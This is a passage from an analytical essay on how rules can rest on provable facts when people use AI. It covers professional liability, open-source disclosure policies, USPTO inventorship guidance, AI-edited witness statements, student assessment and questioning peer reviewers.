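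A rule can use provable facts about the signer's control instead of her contribution. It could make her liable only if the deployer proves that she had the power to refuse, access to the full file and enough time. The deployer would then have a reason to keep evidence of all three. In the example of 40 drafts a day, the number of signatures would show that she lacked the time, so the firm would have to pay.

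This does not help the engineer who had enough time, checked properly and was unlucky. Over 100 calculations she will have one failure on average, while a colleague who never checks will have five. A harm-based rule therefore penalises the colleague more often, but it treats them the same after a single failure. That may be acceptable when the only consequence is compensation, which she can insure against. A criminal conviction or the loss of her licence also condemns her personally, so those penalties should still require proof of fault, even if some careless signers escape them.

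### Deciding what to check

Statements about AI use can help readers decide how closely to check a piece of work. *To Ban or not to Ban* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) analyses the published AI rules of 67 prominent open-source software projects, which let outsiders propose changes to their code. It classifies 14 as mainly excluding AI-generated work, 40 as accepting it under special conditions such as disclosure, and 13 as relying mostly on their ordinary quality standards. The Spec Kit project explains that without disclosure it is harder "to determine how much scrutiny to apply".

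Suppose a maintainer receives 20 proposed changes and can examine ten closely. People wrote ten of them, and one of those contains a serious mistake. AI wrote the other ten, and three of those do. If all contributors disclose their AI use, she examines the AI-written changes and finds three of the four mistakes. Without labels, she would choose at random and find two on average. If half of the AI users hide their use to get a quicker review, she finds only about 2.3 on average, so most of the benefit of labels is lost. Nobody knows how common this is in these projects, and Yang and colleagues leave the question to future research.

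Projects can instead ask for evidence about the change itself. Kornia requires contributors to include the results of tests they ran on their own computers. The llama.cpp project accepts security reports only if they include a working demonstration of the flaw. An AI system could invent test results, but a maintainer can rerun the tests.

However, tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Metasploit developers described AI-assisted submitted work that looked neat but "did nothing it said it did". Some projects therefore also use what insiders know about contributors. A tool called Vouch lets existing participants endorse newcomers before the project considers their work.

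Office workers also want to know what they are receiving. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and surveyed 1,534. They asked an open question about good and bad practice when a co-worker uses AI on work that the respondent receives. Of the roughly 990 people whose answers they analysed, 63.6% mentioned reading and verifying the work before sending it, and 21.8% mentioned being able to judge and explain it. Only 11.9% mentioned disclosing the AI use and its extent, while 5.0% rejected special disclosure or thought that failing to use AI was the real lapse.

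These respondents brought up checking more than five times as often as disclosure, which suggests they care more about whether somebody has checked the work than about who wrote it. A label alone did not satisfy some of them. One complained that colleagues who ask the recipient to verify AI-generated content are "subcontracting the work to ME". However, people who didn't mention disclosure may still want it, and employees elsewhere may feel differently.

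The claim "I checked" is hard to prove in an office, as it is elsewhere, but it is still useful if it is specific. If a colleague writes that he compared the sales totals with the March accounts but did not check the growth forecast, the reader can test one total and then concentrate on the forecast. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary of what AI contributed, what people checked, who checked it and what remains unresolved.

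Colleagues can keep making such statements to each other even if no legal rule depends on them. People who work together every week lose trust in a colleague whose claims prove false, and one respondent described staying "on guard" after receiving careless AI work. But people would stop answering honestly if honest answers led to penalties, as they would under formal disclosure duties.

### Who invented it

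A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Under US law, only people can be inventors, and they must declare under oath that they believe they are the inventors (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A patent's value can therefore depend on what a person contributed.

In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to apply a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about human co-inventors. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) sets out the test's three parts. An inventor had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, make a contribution that was significant relative to the whole invention, and do more than explain what was already known.

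In November 2025, the USPTO withdrew this guidance completely. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the *Pannu* test only when several people worked on an invention. If one person worked with AI, the question is whether she conceived the invention, meaning she formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. AI counts as a tool, like laboratory equipment, even when it generates ideas.

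Suppose our engineer patents a new steel joint with three essential features. She thought of one, and an AI system suggested the other two. Under the 2024 guidance, she could argue that her feature was a significant contribution. Under the current guidance, she must have had a definite idea of all three, which appears to be a stricter test. But she could say she formed that idea when she understood and adopted the AI system's suggestions, since inventors may use ideas from other sources.

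The patent office treats an inventor's ability to describe the invention in detail as important evidence of conception. A description is easy to examine, but a person could have learned it from the AI system that generated the invention. Uribe raises this doubt in *USPTO Issues Revised 2025 Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

Supporters think the new guidance is simpler. Foley's *USPTO Updates Guidance on Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* notes that the old approach treated AI as an unnamed joint inventor, and expects the new one to make the analysis easier. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) calls the change favourable to both patents and AI. Rich and Borella (2025) point out that both sets of guidance rest on the same court decisions. They think the law has not changed, but the office wants examiners to apply it more flexibly.

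Contribution is still part of the law, but the change made examiners less likely to ask about it. They generally presume that the named inventors are the real ones, so a false claim may be discovered only when a competitor challenges the patent, much as with copyright registration. The change also left hard questions open. Mondaq's *USPTO Issues New Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship, Rescinding Its 2024 Guidance* finds little clarity in US law on, for example, whether it matters that a person selected, tested or refined the AI system's result.

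The law firm Nixon Peabody said in an alert that the guidance was still current in November 2026 but does not bind the courts, and that judges had not yet ruled on its approach (summarised by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單*, 2026). The firm also warned that one claim without a human inventor could invalidate a whole patent, so an owner might lose all 20 claims if people conceived 19 and AI conceived the other.

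Patent owners therefore have a reason to collect evidence. Rich and Borella advise keeping logs of prompts. In Nixon Peabody's example, a person who gives an AI system genetic data from cancer patients and asks for genes that meet specific conditions has better evidence than one who asks for any possible treatment. But the log doesn't show where the conditions came from, and the person may have got them from another AI system.

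*Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that buyers should value an AI-assisted invention lower when a court might find that it has no valid human inventor. If a patent would be worth €1 million with a valid inventor and nothing without one, a buyer who sees a 20% chance that a court will find none should value it at €800,000.

Ownership could depend on facts that are easier to prove, such as who filed first or who ran the project. British copyright law already does this for computer-generated works, giving the copyright to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating them. Recognition is harder to base on such facts. Anyone promoting the engineer for her inventiveness would want to know which features she thought of, and would have to rely on colleagues who saw her work.

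People can also be recognized for work other than producing the first draft. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI because colleagues might see it as lazy, and proposes crediting them for verifying facts, interpreting sources and taking final responsibility. An editor can at least see which facts a journalist corrected, but journalists would then put more effort into visible corrections than into checking sources that turn out to need none.

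### Treating human and AI contributions as equivalent

Mukherjee and Chang propose a more general solution. They argue that people and AI agents now influence each other so much that nobody can reliably separate their contributions. For instance, a person might ask an agent for a report on the costs of climate policy, and the agent might shift the report's focus to ethics. If she likes the new focus and asks for more, then after several rounds nobody could tell from her memory or even a perfect log whose idea the final argument was.

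Where reasonable records cannot settle the question, they would treat the two contributions as equivalent when allocating rights and responsibility. They call this functional equivalence and stress that it does not mean people and machines have the same moral status.

In copyright, courts would presume that the person who directed the work was its author. To rely on this presumption, she would have to identify herself, keep records such as prompts and edits, and certify that a human reviewed and approved the result. Clear evidence that AI had produced the work without meaningful human direction would defeat the presumption. Patent law would have to change so that the inventor is whoever directed the process, verified the result and put it into practice, even if the decisive idea came from AI. The engineer could then patent her joint even if AI had suggested all three features, and test reports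 and prototypes would support her claim better than any evidence about her thoughts.

They would make developers of dangerous systems strictly liable and extend the liability of organisations that use those systems. Firms could reduce their liability by proving that they followed good practice in testing, monitoring and oversight. For common but less serious harm, a fund could compensate people without requiring proof of fault, as the US programme for vaccine injuries does.

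The liability proposal best fits the aim of relying on provable facts, because a claimant would need to prove only the harm, its link to the system, and who developed or used the system. The reduction for good practice brings back questions about diligence, but a company's testing programme leaves more evidence than one engineer's review.

The copyright proposal is less successful. The certificate of human review is a self-report, and "meaningful" direction is another threshold that somebody has to judge. The presumption also helps only people whose contributions are hard to separate from the AI's. An artist whose clear records show that AI made a picture by itself could lose protection, while one who thoroughly mixed their own work with the AI's could keep it. Mukherjee and Chang criticise current law for treating similar collaborations differently because one is easier to trace, but their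 presumption could do the same.

They also reject a separate right for AI output, partly because it might flood markets with cheap protected works. Their own rule could have that effect if one person directed an AI system to make 1,000 pictures a day and approved them all. A fee for each registration might limit this without anyone having to measure human effort.

### Witnesses and students

Sometimes a person is asked for something because her own contribution matters. A court hears a witness because she saw or heard something, so even a polished statement is less useful if its details came from someone else.

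Suppose a witness remembers a site manager saying that the beam "looked a bit light". In her written statement, an AI system changes this to "he expressed concern that the beam was undersized", which makes the manager sound much more certain. After reading the statement several times, she may sincerely remember the stronger version. A lawyer can question her at trial, but by then she may no longer remember the original words.

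In a 2026 consultation, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, proposed that lawyers declare that AI had not generated the content of a trial witness statement, including by rephrasing or strengthening the evidence. The declaration covers a specific act, so a lawyer who makes it falsely risks professional discipline. But it is as hard to prove as any other claim that nobody used AI, and the lawyer may not know whether the witness used a chatbot at home.

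An audio recording of the first interview, made before anyone drafts a statement, would be better evidence. The court could compare the witness's words with the final text, whether a person or an AI system edited it. The recording would still miss anything she had discussed with an AI system beforehand. Lawyers would also object to handing it over, because conversations with witnesses while preparing a case are usually confidential. A court could limit the intrusion by having an independent person keep the recording and open it only if the wording becomes important.

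Universities have an easier problem when they want to know what a student can do. They can have her analyse a structure in a supervised examination, and then it doesn't matter who wrote her homework. An examination cannot easily test a project that takes months, but the university can let her complete the project at home and then ask her to redo part of it under supervision, with a longer beam or a different load. This would still not show who had the original idea, which matters more for a research degree.

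### Questioning people afterwards

As an alternative to asking who contributed what, Ye proposes that institutions identify the most important judgments and require a person to explain, endorse and defend each one, and to correct it if it proves wrong. In peer review, these would include the assessments of the paper's originality and weaknesses, and the final recommendation. The reviewer would not have to keep every prompt.

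Whether somebody endorsed a judgment is easy to record. Whether she understood it is harder, and Ye does not test whether later questioning can establish that. Suppose an editor asks a reviewer five questions about her review, and she passes if she answers at least four correctly. With invented chances of answering each question correctly, the results would be:

| Reviewer | Chance of a correct answer | Passes |
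|---|---|---|
| Understood the review, questioned the same week | 90% | 92% |
| Understood the review, questioned a year later | 60% | 34% |
| Never understood it, questioned without notice | 40% | 9% |
| Never understood it, had an evening to prepare | 80% | 74% |

Questioning reviewers promptly and without notice separates the two kinds of reviewer well. If questioning our engineer about her calculations worked equally well, and her firm questioned her about one in ten of them, a penalty of about €2,400 for failing would deter her from skipping the €200 check. If she had an evening to prepare, the penalty would have to be about €11,000, leaving aside the cost of the evening's work.

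When questioned a year later, a careful reviewer who has forgotten the details does worse than a careless one who has prepared. Questioning an engineer after a beam has failed may therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether she understood her calculation when she signed it.

The questions should also go beyond the written text. If a reviewer says that an experiment was too small, the editor could ask what size would have satisfied her, or which result would change her mind. The editor would have to question her live and make sure that no AI system was supplying the answers. Even then, people who are nervous or working in a second language might answer poorly despite understanding everything, so a poor answer should lead to another conversation before a penalty.

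Editors can question a sample of reviewers in a manageable amount of time. If a conference received 53,000 reviews and its editors spent 15 minutes per review questioning reviewers about 5% of them, the conversations would take about 660 hours in total.

Under Ye's approach, the reviewers' opinions could still stop being independent. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a flaw. If they work independently, at least one of them will notice it 87.5% of the time. If all three ask the same AI system for criticisms, and it has the same 50% chance, the chance that any of them notices the flaw may be no better than 50%. Each reviewer could understand and defend what they wrote, but the paper would in effect have had only one review.

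A conference could ask reviewers to record a first opinion before it gives them access to an AI system or to each other's reviews, but they might still use a chatbot on another screen. For the few papers where independence matters most, the conference could ask one reviewer to work under supervision.

### Where contribution still matters

A rule-maker can drop contribution when another fact serves the same purpose, but otherwise needs a better way to prove it.

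| Purpose | Does the person's own part matter? | Provable basis for a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating someone for harm | No | The harm, its cause, and who signed or used the system |
| Deciding how closely to check work | Only as a guide | Tests that the recipient can repeat |
| Punishing a signer | Yes | Her authority, time and access, plus proof of fault |
| Deciding who owns an invention | Under current US law | If the law changed, who ran the project and tested the result |
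| Certifying a skill | Yes | Supervised work |
| Establishing what a witness remembers | Yes | A recording made before drafting |
| Showing that a reviewer understands her review | Her understanding matters, not her share of the writing | Prompt questioning without notice |
| Getting independent opinions | Yes | Separate first opinions, with supervision where the stakes justify it |

Supervision is impractical for some work whose origins matter. The QEMU software project declines code it believes came from AI, because the copyright status of such code is uncertain, but it can't watch volunteers around the world write their code. The mpv project allows AI assistance if the contributor takes full responsibility and confirms that the project may use the code under its licence. This makes the contributor accountable but, like the Linux sign-off, doesn't establish where the code came from. A project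 could also search for close matches with existing code, which would expose some copying without anyone having to establish who wrote the new version.
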